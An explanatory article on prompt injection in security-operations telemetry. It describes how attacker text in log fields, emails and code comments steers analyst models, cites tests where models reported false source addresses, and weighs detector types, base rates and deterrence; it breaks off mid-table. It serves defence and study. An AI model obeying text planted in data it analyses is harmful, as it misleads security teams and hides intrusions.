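# Screening security telemetry for prompt injection and treating detected attempts as signs of intrusion

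## Attacker-written text in security data, and how it is screened

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organization's computer systems for intruders. It reads the records those systems produce, triages alerts and responds to break-ins. SOCs increasingly use language models to do some of this reading. But outsiders write much of what these models read, so an attacker can put instructions to the model in the records of the attack. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

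One defence is a detector that checks the text before it reaches the model. A bolder proposal treats any attempt to address the model as evidence of an intrusion. Both use the same software, the first to determine whether a text really addresses a model and the second to determine whether its author is hostile.

### What a SOC reads

Telemetry is the general word for the logs, alerts, emails, files and other records that a security team collects. *To SOC or not to SOC?*, a 2023 post by David S for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes the main tool of security monitoring, a SIEM (security information and event management). This software collects logs, correlates them, checks them against rules and issues alerts. Analysts then triage the alerts, deciding which to investigate further. *Build an SOC*, guidance from the NCSC's Dutch counterpart, NCSC-NL, lists servers, firewalls,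 web applications, antivirus software and industrial control systems as sources of logs.

Most organizations generate more digital data than a security operations center (SOC) can process, and the excess overwhelms both tools and analysts, according to MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022). This makes it appealing to use an analyst model, a language model that classifies, summarizes or investigates telemetry for a SOC. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) names Microsoft Security Copilot and Google Security AI Workbench as examples. In the common design it describes, software fetches a batch of logs or alerts and pastes it into the model's input with a request for a label, a summary or a recommended response. Some teams use agents (models that can call tools and take actions) at every stage from triage to autonomous response, according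 to Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster abstract for DEF CON 34.

### How an outsider's words reach the model

When someone visits a website, their browser sends the page's URL and a user agent, a line of text that identifies the browser and its version. The server writes both into its log. But anyone with a little programming skill can send a request without a real browser and put other text in either place. The log also keeps whatever someone types as a username in a failed login attempt.

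Pandey and Bhujang list six fields that can contain attacker-written text: the user agent, the URL, the body of a request, the domain name in a lookup, the attempted username and the raw message. They assume an attacker who has no password and no access to the internal network. The attacker sends traffic to a public service, and the defender's own logging copies the text into the security data.

LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* reports tests of several of these routes. The tester planted instructions in the user agent and URL of a web request, in the username of a failed remote login, and in the username and domain fields of a failed Windows login. Each time, a model asked to summarize the log followed the instructions and reported a false source address. In the Windows case it also named the wrong machine, a payroll computer, which could have led an analyst to investigate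 the wrong place. Field lengths gave little protection, since the Windows log kept several times as many characters as the tester had expected from the documentation. These were single successes on short extracts with unnamed models, so they show that such attacks can work but not how often.

Attackers can use this route in commercial products too. *Read Between The Logs* (Matan, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the security company Tenable, described text in a user agent that sat in a customer's cloud logs until a defender asked Google's Gemini Cloud Assist to explain the entry, which made the text part of the assistant's prompt. Real pipelines cut and rewrite fields on the way to the model, so a field that is dangerous in one SOC may be harmless in another. Seymour therefore tested field by field whether planted text survives ingestion into a production SIEM and still steers the agents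 that read its data.

Attackers can reach a model even more easily through email, because they only have to send a message for the filter to read. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named automated spam detection as a route for attack in *Not what you've signed up for*, which introduced indirect prompt injection. In source code, attackers can put text in comments, which programmers write for each other and the computer skips. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, built test scenarios for coding agents with the attacker's text in comments, configuration files and descriptions of proposed changes. An analyst model that examines suspicious code reads the same kinds of text, and some real malware samples contain text addressed to AI tools.

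### Why the model does not simply ignore it

Prompt injection is text that someone places in a model's input to make the model follow their instructions instead of its operator's. It is indirect when the text arrives inside data the model was asked to read, as in every case above.

Prompt injection is named after an older attack, SQL injection. SQL is the language of database commands. If a website pastes a visitor's search term straight into such a command, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL instead, and the database will run it. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command.

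No such cure exists for language models, and David C argues that there may never be one in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 NCSC post. A database engine handles commands and data differently, but a language model receives one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next one. The operator's instruction and the attacker's user agent are both just earlier tokens in that sequence. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, likewise says that these models combine the data and instruction channels, so whoever controls the data can affect what the system does.

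How badly a model separates the two is something one can measure. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, treat a model g as a function of two inputs, an instruction s and some data d. They add a small extra request x, once to the data and once to the instruction, and compare the outputs:

sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

D measures how different two output distributions are, and E is the average over many examples. A model that keeps data and instructions apart should behave very differently in the two cases and so score high, while a model that only concatenates its inputs scores zero.

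Nobody can compute exactly how well a real model separates instructions from data, so researchers use an approximate score. One test task asks for the sentiment of a passage about a failed product launch, and the passage ends with a request for the name for a group of crows. The word "murder" does not belong in the sentiment analysis, so if it appears, the model answered a question that it should only have analyzed. Among the cases where the model's output contains such a word when the request is in the instruction, the score is the share where the word is absent when the request is in the data. Across 9,160 such examples, every model tested fell well short of good separation, and rewording the prompt or retraining the model either helped little or made the model less useful.

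Those models date from 2024, and newer ones resist better. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 frontier models, and the success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for, so the organizers treat these rates as an upper bound on the success of single-turn attacks, not as a forecast of real attacks. *INFUSE* (2026), a more recent benchmark of agents, found that 19.6% of attack runs succeeded when a language model judged the outcome and 15.4% under a mechanical check. The two studies count different things, since the competition's figures include many clumsy attempts, and neither study tested SOC work. Still, no model in the competition had a success rate of zero, and an attacker who can write to a log for free can keep trying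 after many failures.

### Three records

Three invented records show where the questions about text and about motive come apart.

| Record | Content | Does it address a model? | Is the writer hostile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A web request that carries a SQL injection against the company's database | No | Yes |
| B | The same request, with a sentence in the user agent that tells the AI analyst to mark it benign | Yes | Yes |
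| C | A help-desk ticket in which an employee quotes that sentence in order to report it | Only the quoted sentence does | No |

Record A is a plain attack and contains nothing for a prompt-injection detector to flag. Record B contains AI-directed text, meaning text written for a language model to read, whether hostile or not. It follows a pattern that Pandey and Bhujang identify as peculiar to logs, in which a single request contains both the attack and an instruction to overlook it.

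Record C also reflects a real kind of case. Splunk, a maker of SIEM software, publishes a detection rule for prompt injection whose known false positives include conversations in which users discuss or report injection attempts they saw elsewhere. The employee is trying to help, so the ticket is not a prompt injection, although it contains the same words as one. The model may still follow those words, even though the writer meant no harm. In an example from Zverev and colleagues, a friendly email about a team-building event asks its human reader to send back a confirmation, and a model told only to summarize the email sends the confirmation itself.

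### From collection to analysis

Screening begins when the SIEM or the mail system collects a record. A program then extracts the text, which may involve decoding a URL, unpacking an attachment or stripping an email's formatting. NIST notes that attackers encode injections or hide them in parts of a document that people do not see. If the detector and the analyst model receive different versions of the text, the detector may miss an injection that the model reads.

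Next, the injection detector, which may be a rule set or a trained classifier, scores the text from 0 to 1. Suppose it gives Record A 0.05, Record B 0.93 and Record C 0.90. The pipeline compares each score with a threshold the SOC chose. At a threshold of 0.80, the detector flags B and C. Raising the threshold to 0.92 would keep it from flagging Record C, the employee's ticket, but it would then miss a slightly milder version of Record B.

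What happens to a flagged record is a separate decision, with four main options.

- Block it, so that the model never receives it. This suits a customer-service chatbot better than a SOC. Record B is evidence of a database attack, and if nobody reads it the attacker has got what he wanted. Seymour counts denial of analysis among the things an attacker can achieve. Blocking makes sense only if a person picks up the record.
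- Strip out the suspicious passage and pass on the rest. This turns Record B into something close to Record A, which is a good result. It also removes from Record C the very sentence that the employee wanted to report, so the SOC needs to keep the original.
- Label the text as untrusted data and tell the model not to obey it. The evidence stays whole. The model still reads the injection, though, and Pandey and Bhujang conclude from their tests that such tags are insufficient alone.
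- Escalate it to a human analyst, or add it to other evidence. A match on Splunk's rule, for example, becomes a finding with a risk score.

The analyst model runs only after this screening, on whatever the pipeline has let through. A SOC can combine the options, for instance by stripping flagged text from the model's copy and giving a person the original. However, a detector is no more trustworthy than other software exposed to attackers. NIST warns that detectors built on language models can themselves be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the model they are meant to protect.

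### Counting the errors

Imagine 1,000 records that somebody has checked by hand, 50 of which contain an injection. Tickets like Record C count as injection-free. The detector produces these results:

| | Injection | No injection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 19 | 64 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 931 | 936 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real injections that the detector flags, here 45 out of 50, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of injection-free records that the detector flags, 19 out of 950, or 2%. Precision is the share of flags that are real injections, 45 out of 64, or about 70%.

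In this table, 30% of flags are wrong even though the false-positive rate is 2%. Precision, the share of flags that are right, depends on the base rate, which is the share of unscreened records that contain an injection. The 5% base rate used here was chosen for convenience.

None of the three measures counts hostile people. The 45 correct flags classify the text correctly, but the table does not record why anyone wrote it.

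### Two claims

Screening keeps the analyst model from being misled only if the detector catches the injections that would change the model's output, and these may not be the easiest to recognize. David C is wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. False alarms must also be few enough for the SOC to handle, and the response to a flag must not hide the evidence.

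The evidence claim is that an attempt to instruct the model is itself strong evidence of hostile intent. A precedent is what the researcher Thomas Roccia calls indicators of prompt compromise. The security company dogesec explains that threat intelligence analysts have long treated certain files, network addresses and domains as signs of an attack, and that a prompt can be such a sign too. The claim is appealing because an ordinary visitor to a website has no reason to tell the company's AI analyst that his request is benign, while the person who wrote Record B plainly had one.

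But Record B was already suspicious because it contained a database attack. The interesting cases are those where the injection is the only thing wrong, and some of these have nothing to do with an intrusion. David C's example of an indirect injection is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. The injection is real and dishonest, but the applicant is trying to get an interview rather than access to the network.

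How strongly a detected injection suggests an intrusion depends on who could have written the record. An intrusion indicator is an observation that raises the probability of an intrusion enough to justify an investigation. Anyone on the internet can add text to a public web server's log by sending the server a request, so an injection found there may come from an attacker who never got in. The same text would be much more alarming in a record that only a logged-in employee's account could have created.

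## Base rates and the evidential value of a flag

In the table of 1,000 records above, one record in twenty contains an injection. At that rate, a SOC that collects a million records a day would face 50,000 injections, which is hard to believe. If the real number is closer to ten a day, nearly all of the same detector's flags will be wrong.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is simplest with odds, which set the chance that something is true against the chance that it is false. A probability of 5%, for example, is odds of 1 to 19. The rule is then a single multiplication:

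posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a hypothesis is true before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. When the evidence is a flag and the hypothesis is that the text contains an injection, the likelihood ratio is the detector's recall divided by its false-positive rate.

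The detector in the table had a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%, so its likelihood ratio is 45. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 19 by 45 gives posterior odds of 45 to 19, which match the 70% precision calculated from the counts. In a SOC where one event in 100,000 contains an injection, the detector's likelihood ratio is still 45, provided that the harmless text there is no harder to classify. But the prior odds are 1 to 99,999, so the posterior odds are 45 to 99,999, and only about one flag in 2,200 is correct.

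### Axelsson's argument

Stefan Axelsson described this problem in his 2000 paper *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, starting with the example of a medical test. The test is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who wrongly test positive far outnumber the sick. Most people guess a much higher figure because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

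Axelsson then imagined a small computer site with a few dozen users, one security officer and a million audit records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 20 records in a million belong to an intrusion. Even if a detector catches every intrusion and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, only 66% of its alarms are right. If it catches 70% of intrusions at the same false-positive rate, 58% are right. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are right even if it catches every intrusion. In this example, precision depends much more on the false-positive rate than on the share of intrusions caught.

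He expected the security officer to give up on the alarms well before that point, perhaps when half of them were false. He extrapolated this from studies of people who operate power stations, paper mills and large ships, because nobody had run such experiments on intrusion detection. He acknowledged that the figure of two intrusions a day was also an assumption.

Axelsson's false-positive rates apply to "events" of ten records each, which makes 100,000 events a day. A rate of 1 in 1,000 means 100 false alarms daily. If he had counted single records, the same rate would have meant 1,000. The unit matters just as much for an injection detector, which might score one log line, one email or a whole batch of lines bound for a prompt. A SOC that screens batches of 100 lines makes a hundredth as many decisions, but each flag leaves an analyst with 100 lines to search. The detector's error rate on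 batches may also differ from its rate on single lines.

Erbacher (2022) revisited the argument two decades later in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and concluded that it still held. He thought people in the field agreed that false-alarm rates should be low but had no clear idea how low.

### A million events a day

Suppose a SOC screens a million events a day, ten of which contain a prompt injection, using a detector with 90% recall. The detector catches nine of the ten injections, and the number of false flags depends entirely on its false-positive rate.

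| False-positive rate | True flags a day | False flags a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | about 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.01% | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| 9 in a million | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 9 | 1 | 90% |

To find the rate needed for 50% precision, write π for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate. Precision is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

and it equals one half when the two terms in the denominator are equal, so that f = πr / (1 − π). With ten injections among a million events and a recall of 0.9, f is 9 / 999,990, or about nine in a million. Better recall would hardly help. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, a detector that caught all ten injections would have a precision of 9% instead of 8%.

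Researchers who test injection detectors know that false positives matter, but the standard they consider strict is far looser than this. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports recall at a false-positive rate of 1%, because a deployed detector sees far more harmless text than injections. At that rate, the detector in the example would produce 10,000 false flags a day.

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) calculated how lower base rates would affect the precision of detectors they had trained. The best detector had a precision of 89% with nine harmless items for every injection. With 999 harmless items for every injection, the same error rates imply a precision of 7%. Both figures correspond to a likelihood ratio of about 75, so precision would be below 0.1% if one event in 100,000 were an injection.

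The same thing happens to detectors that look for signs of a successful injection in an agent's behavior. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations of software that reads the record of an agent's tool calls. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. One detector they built would score a random attack above a random harmless session 88% of the time, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise 12 false alerts for every true one, a precision of 7.6%. Precision also varied from 3.9% to 11.7% when they changed the share of harmless sessions that resembled attacks.

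That last result calls for caution with all such calculations, including the ones here, because a detector's false-positive rate depends on the text it screens. Harmless text about security produces far more false alarms than ordinary text does. But where the error rates are known, Bayes' rule predicts precision well. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) tested one detector on three pools of data. In two of them, nearly every item was a real positive, and precision averaged 95.5%. In the third, only 10.5% of items were real positives, and precision was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% that Bayes' rule predicted. The detector had a poor false-positive rate of 36%, but the first two pools could not show this because they contained almost no negatives.

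A SOC can raise precision without a better detector by screening fewer events. If only 50,000 of the million daily events contain free text from outsiders, and all ten injections are among them, a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.01% raises about five false flags, and precision rises from 8% to 64%. This estimate is somewhat optimistic, because the machine-generated events that the SOC stopped screening were probably the easiest to classify.

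### From the text to its author

Precision answers only the question about the text. To get from a flag to a hostile person takes another step, and a flag can lead there in two ways. The text may really address a model and have a hostile author. Or the detector may be wrong about the text, although whoever wrote it is hostile anyway, like the author of the database attack in Record A. Adding the two gives

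P(hostile | flag) = p·h + (1 − p)·b

Here p is precision (a flag is correct if the text is directed at an AI), h is the share of AI-directed text written by hostile authors, and b is the corresponding share for false alarms.

For the detector with a false-positive rate of 0.01%, p is 0.083. If h is 0.9 and b is 0.3, which are illustrative values and not measured ones, the formula gives 0.075 + 0.275, or about 35%. This detector raises 109 flags a day. About eight of the nine true flags and 30 of the 100 false ones have hostile authors, for a total of about 38.

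About four in five of the hostile authors counted in that 35% never addressed a model. They wrote events like Record A, which the detector flagged by mistake. The 35% therefore largely reflects how many attackers send text to this SOC, and it is very weak evidence that addressing a model is a sign of hostility.

As long as most flags are wrong, the motives of people who write text for AI systems hardly affect a flag's evidential value. Many of them mean no harm, so suppose h is 50%, meaning that only half of real AI-directed text is hostile. The total then falls from 35% to 32%, a change no analyst would notice. If precision were 90%, the same change in h would lower the total from 84% to 48%.

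The value of b also needs some defence. The nearest real comparison is *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), in which Yang, Chen and colleagues sorted 14.4 million network alerts by cause. The alerts came from the SOC of a supercomputing center at the University of Illinois between December 2020 and July 2022. Failed attacks accounted for 27% of them, and successful attacks for only 0.01%. Another 49% were benign triggers, in which the rule matched correctly but the event had an acceptable explanation, such as a scan by a contractor hired to test the center's defences. The team could not explain the remaining 24%.

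So a hostile share of 0.3 is not absurd, but it is hardly a measurement of b. The alerts came from network rules at one unusually open research site, and nearly all the attempted attacks were scans, which contain no sentences for an injection detector to misread. On a public web server b could be much higher, and in a queue of employees' help-desk tickets it could be close to zero. It would also change with the detector's threshold, because a looser threshold flags more ordinary text.

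Yang and colleagues' figures also show that few hostile attempts led to intrusions. They counted 3.9 million alerts from failed attempts and 1,114 from successful attacks, 1,101 of which came from a single break-in through a misconfigured database. Activity that looks hostile can also be benign. The most persistent "attacker" in their data, active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test its defences.

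### When a flag adds something

A flag is useful to a SOC to the extent that it changes what analysts believe or do. Signatures (rules that match the patterns of known attacks) have long existed for database attacks, and Record A matched one. If that signature is right 95% of the time, a flag from the injection detector could raise the probability of an attack by at most five percentage points, and an analyst would have investigated the record anyway.

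The detector's flag may add nothing. If the detector flagged Record A because a database command looks a little like an instruction, then it reacted to the same characters as the signature. Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only when the pieces of evidence are independent, given the truth about the author, so multiplying them here would count one observation twice.

A flag on a quiet event, one that no other rule has matched, is less likely to point to a hostile author. Suppose signatures had already caught 28 of the 30 hostile authors behind false alarms and five of the eight who wrote real injections. The SOC would have found those 33 without an injection detector. If the signatures matched none of the harmless events, 76 flags would remain, and five of them, about 7%, would be on events with hostile authors.

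This result is more useful than the 35%, although it looks worse. If one quiet event in 10,000 has a hostile author, the flag raises the probability of a hostile author from 0.01% to 7%, an increase of more than 600 times. The SOC also finds five people it would otherwise have missed. Whether that justifies 76 investigations depends on how long an investigation takes and what those five were doing.

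*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma for intrusion detection generally. Hackers are so rare among users that even a user flagged by a good system may be more likely to be honest than not. A firm that acts on every signal pays for many false alarms, but ignoring them all makes the system useless. The paper proposes policies that use waiting times to decide how to respond.

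A SOC can apply a similar idea by holding a flag until there is further evidence about its source. Suppose the source of a flagged quiet event later shows behavior that is 50 times as common among hostile sources as among harmless ones. If this behavior is independent of the flag, odds of 5 to 71 become 250 to 71, a probability of 78%. Used this way, the flag is a hunting signal, a detection too noisy to raise an alert alone.

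### The attacker's choice

The base rate, assumed fixed so far, can change because attackers decide whether to write injections. A SOC that treats injections as evidence of intrusion gives attackers a reason to leave them out.

An attacker who is already going to attack can expect two changes if he adds AI-directed text. The chance that the SOC overlooks the attack rises by some amount Δs, because the analyst model may obey him. The chance that the SOC discovers him rises by Δd, because a detector may flag the text. If suppression is worth G to him and discovery costs him C, adding the text pays only when

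Δs · G > Δd · C

A rule that escalates flags to a human analyst works by raising Δd. For an attack that would otherwise go unnoticed, Δd is roughly the detector's recall, times the share of flags the SOC investigates, times the chance that an investigation finds the attacker.

Suppose the text has a 5% chance of suppressing the attack, and that suppression is worth 100 to the attacker. The left side is then 5. An intruder who is quietly using a stolen password has a lot to lose, so assume that he also loses 100 if discovered. If recall is 90% and investigations always succeed, the rule deters him once the SOC investigates more than about 6% of flags, or six or seven of the 109 a day. Deterrence can therefore work even when most flags are false and most go unread, provided the attacker knows or suspects that the rule exists and cannot predict which flags the analysts will pick.

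An attacker who scans the whole internet from rented machines loses little if the SOC discovers him, because it blocks one address and he uses another. With a discovery cost of 1, the right side is at most 0.9 even if analysts investigate every flag, so the rule cannot deter him. Many attackers may be in this position. Yang and colleagues found that about 75% of attacking addresses were active on only one day, although one person can use many addresses.

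The rule also fails when the attack is already conspicuous, as in Record B. If a signature would catch the database attack anyway, adding a message to the model barely raises the attacker's chance of being discovered. The message might still persuade the model that triages the alert to dismiss it, so the attacker has good reason to include the message.

Flags are weaker evidence of intrusion if careful attackers avoid triggering them. A careful intruder has the most to lose by adding injected text to an event that would otherwise go unnoticed, and those are the events where a flag would be most useful to the SOC. The attackers who keep adding it will tend to be those who are easy to catch, already visible, or unaware of the rule.

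*Assessing the Value of Detective Control in IT Security* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2002) models the same kind of choice for hacking in general, as a game in which a dishonest user decides whether to hack and a firm decides how often to check its logs by hand. The hacker weighs his gain against the penalty times the chance that a check catches him. Adding an intrusion detection system can reduce hacking if its recall is high enough relative to the ratio of gain to expected penalty. Below that point it can increase hacking, because the absence of an alarm reassures the firm and it checks unflagged users less, which helps the hackers the system misses. *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* (2005) also found a critical detection rate, and concluded that the benefit comes from deterrence rather than from better detection in itself.

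An injection detector could backfire in the same way if a SOC let its analyst model close unflagged events with less human review than before. An attacker whose text got past the detector would then be less likely to be caught than if the SOC had no detector.

Recall also matters more in these models than it did in Axelsson's analysis. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) studies a game in which a sender may lie about what he is, a receiver must guess, and a detector sometimes exposes the lie. Detectors with high recall encouraged more honesty than detectors with few false positives. The game is stylized, with two types of sender and two possible messages, and in some cases deceivers even gained from a more accurate detector. The result might still apply here, because an attacker is deterred by a high chance that his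 own text will be flagged, not by false flags on other people's harmless tickets. False positives matter to him indirectly, since analysts who have stopped reading flags will not find him.

Successful deterrence would also make each remaining flag less informative. If the rule cut injections from ten a day to one, the detector with a false-positive rate of 0.01% would still raise 100 false flags a day, and precision would fall from 8% to about 1%. The SOC would then be tempted to stop investigating, and attackers who noticed would again have reason to add the text. A rule that sends every flag to a person also lets attackers waste analysts' time by triggering alerts deliberately.

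## How injection detectors work and which attacks they miss

A detector's recall and false-positive rate, which the calculations so far took as given, depend on what it looks for and how closely a SOC's records resemble the text its makers tested it on. Detectors range from lists of suspicious phrases to language models, and each type misses different attacks.

### Phrases and word counts

The simplest detector compares the text of a log field or an email with a list of regular expressions, which are search patterns that allow some variation in wording, and reports whether any of them match. The patterns are based on wording from earlier attacks, such as a demand to disregard previous instructions. This method takes very little computing power, and an analyst can see which pattern matched.

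In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested the rules of his own open-source tool on 8,276 attacks from three benchmarks that he had not used to write the rules. They caught about 92% of the attacks that openly told a model to override its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of the subtler injections, which read like ordinary requests and contain no override wording. The benchmarks contained only attacks, so these figures measure only recall.

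A word-frequency classifier learns its cues from examples instead of a hand-written list. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, built one for email with up to 30,000 single words and two-word phrases. Each term i in a message gets a value xᵢ, which is high if the term is frequent in that message but rare in the whole collection (a measure called TF-IDF). Training gives each term a weight wᵢ, positive if it points to an attack and negative if it points to harmless mail. The output is a score between 0 and 1,

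score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σ wᵢxᵢ)))

where b is a constant. An ordinary computer can do this for every record a SOC collects.

But the classifier doesn't take meaning into account, and it may learn the quirks of its training data. Hashmi and colleagues took 500 attacks and replaced three strings specific to their benchmark, including the address attackers had to email. The replacements didn't change what the attacks were meant to achieve, yet the recall of a detector that used only text and rules fell from 82% to 55%.

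### Fine-tuned encoders

An encoder is a language model that converts a text into a numerical representation instead of writing a reply. It represents each token based on the tokens around it, so it can in principle distinguish "ignore the earlier ticket" from "ignore your instructions". Developers take an encoder that has already learned general language and train it further on labelled examples of attacks and harmless text. A small final layer then outputs the probability that a new text is an attack.

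Most detectors that a SOC can download are of this type. The security company ProtectAI has released two versions of a detector based on the DeBERTa encoder. PIGuard also uses DeBERTa, with extra training to reduce over-defense, which is the flagging of harmless text that resembles an attack. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 comes in two sizes. All of these detectors recognize attacks by their resemblance to training examples. This is broader than matching a fixed phrase, but it still depends on which attacks the developers had collected.

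Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, timed several detectors on a laptop, using texts with a median length of 37 words. Prompt Guard 2 took 31 milliseconds per text and PIGuard took 43, so screening a million short events on one laptop would take about nine hours with Prompt Guard 2 and twelve with PIGuard. Their own detector, DeFuse, which combines word vectors with a linear classifier, took 1.2 milliseconds per text and would finish in about 20 minutes. The computation required is therefore not a major obstacle to screening with an encoder, at least for short records.

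### Detectors that run a language model

A known-answer test checks what a text does to a model. *DataSentinel* (2025) generates a random key of, for example, seven characters and tells a detection model to repeat it while ignoring the text that follows. If the key is missing from the output, the text has diverted the model, and the detector flags it. In symbols, with g for the detection model, s for the instruction, k for the key and x for the text,

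flag x if k ∉ g(s + x)

The output is yes or no, so a SOC has no threshold to adjust. Each check requires one run of a language model.

Another approach uses a model's internal values to detect injections. PIShield passes the text through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and takes the 4,096 numbers that represent the last token at layer 13 of 32. A linear classifier turns them into a score. This took 139 milliseconds per text in the timing test. If the analyst model is also Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it has already computed these numbers, so the check adds only about 0.6 milliseconds. But a SOC that rents its analyst model over the internet usually cannot access these numbers.

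A detector that reads a model's internal state uses whatever cue distinguishes injected from clean text there, rather than one chosen by hand. PIShield's cue may be the presence of any instruction. Szczepaniak and colleagues found that its released version flagged 98% of harmless texts from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers, but none from Wikipedia.

A SOC can also use a language model to judge the text. Hashmi and colleagues had OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini return the probability of an attack and a short reason. The judge can consider meaning and context, but it needs a full model request for every item and has to read the attacker's words. Many texts also received exactly the same probability, which limits how finely a SOC can set the threshold.

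To protect the analyst model, a SOC wants to catch text that would change the model's output, and a known-answer test comes closest to measuring that. To find intruders, the SOC also wants to catch clumsy attempts that no model would follow, because a failed attempt is still evidence about its author. A list of patterns may be better at finding these. Neither method can distinguish Record B from Record C, which quotes Record B.

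### What telemetry does to the text

Most detectors were trained on prose or chat messages, but logs often contain encoded text. Browsers replace spaces and some punctuation in URLs with codes, and other records may contain whole encoded commands. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) found that Prompt Guard 2 caught only 2% to 23% of jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its rules) that were encoded or similarly disguised. A SOC can decode a field before screening it, but there may be several plausible ways to decode it, and screening each extra version adds another chance of a false positive.

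Usernames and domain names are difficult to screen because they are so short. A word-frequency classifier may find only two or three terms to weigh. One of Munirathinam's detectors looks for a change of writing style within a text and is designed to give no result on short inputs. Joining all the fields of a record gives the detector more text to analyze, but surrounds a short injection with a lot of harmless material.

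Files and long emails have to be split into windows, since the encoders above accept about 512 tokens at a time. The usual method is to score each window and give the file the highest score. An injection then stands out wherever it is in the file, but each additional window adds another chance of a false alarm.

### How windows multiply errors

If each harmless window has a probability p of triggering the detector, and windows err independently, then a harmless file with N windows gets flagged with probability

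1 − (1 − p)^N

At a false-positive rate of 0.1% per window, a file of 200 windows has an 18% chance of a false flag. To keep the rate for the whole file at some target α, the rate for each window must be

1 − (1 − α)^(1/N)

which is roughly α/N when α is small. In the earlier example of a million events a day, a detector needed a false-positive rate of nine in a million for half its flags to be right. If each of those events were a file of 200 windows, the rate per window would have to be about one in 22 million.

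Szczepaniak and colleagues measured this effect with DeFuse, which reads text in 15-word windows that advance five words at a time. They cut harmless emails to fixed lengths and scored them at the detector's default threshold. A false-positive rate of 2% per window, chosen here to fit their results, reproduces most of them closely.

| Length of harmless text | Windows | Predicted share flagged | Measured share flagged |
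|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 2 | 4% | 6% |
| 100 words | 18 | 30% | 31% |
| 250 words | 48 | 62% | 58% |
| 500 words | 98 | 86% | 86% |
| 2,000 words | 398 | over 99.9% | 100% |

The detector could still tell attacks from harmless text as well as before. At 2,000 words, it would score a random injected document above a random harmless one 99.8% of the time. The threshold was wrong for long documents, and a SOC could correct this by setting a different threshold for each range of lengths.

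The close fit does not prove that the windows were independent. Neighbouring windows shared ten of their fifteen words, so an odd phrase could trigger the detector in several of them at once. A higher error rate across fewer separate stretches of text would produce much the same curve.

Assuming that errors in different windows are independent gives close to the highest possible share of harmless files flagged. With 200 windows per file and an average error rate of 0.1% per window, that share can't exceed 20%, which it reaches only if no file contains more than one error. If the errors instead filled every window of a few files, only 0.1% of files would be flagged. Real errors tend to cluster, because log files repeat the same lines and some kinds of file are harder to classify than others. Suppose that 1% of files are security manuals in which every window has a 10% chance of a false flag,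 and that the other 99% never trigger the detector. The average is still 0.1% per window, but only about 1% of files get flagged, although analysts get the same manuals every time.

Such differences between kinds of text also mean that a threshold may not carry over to new data. Szczepaniak and colleagues set one to flag 5% of harmless emails from the Enron public research collection. The same threshold flagged 84% of full-length government reports, which had about 1,335 windows each. The researchers attribute the increase to length, but the threshold also flagged 18% of ordinary web pages, whose median length was close to that of the Enron emails. A few very long pages may not account for all of that.

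### Nine detectors and a web agent

Developers usually test a detector on attacks much like those in its training data. Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues (2026), in *MUZZLE*, instead used attacks that an automated system had refined against web agents, which are models that operate a browser for a user. The system tracked an agent's actions, searched websites for places where an outsider could add text, and rewrote its injected instructions until the agent began to follow them. It did not refine the attacks against any detector.

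Afterwards the team ran nine detectors on page contents that the agents had read. The sample had 109 clean observations and 817 injected ones. The team also ran the detectors on the 79 attack texts without the surrounding page.

| Detector | Injected pages flagged | Attack texts alone flagged | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 32.2% | 1.3% | 5.5% |
| ProtectAI, version 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
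| ProtectAI, version 2 | 89.5% | 55.7% | 98.2% |
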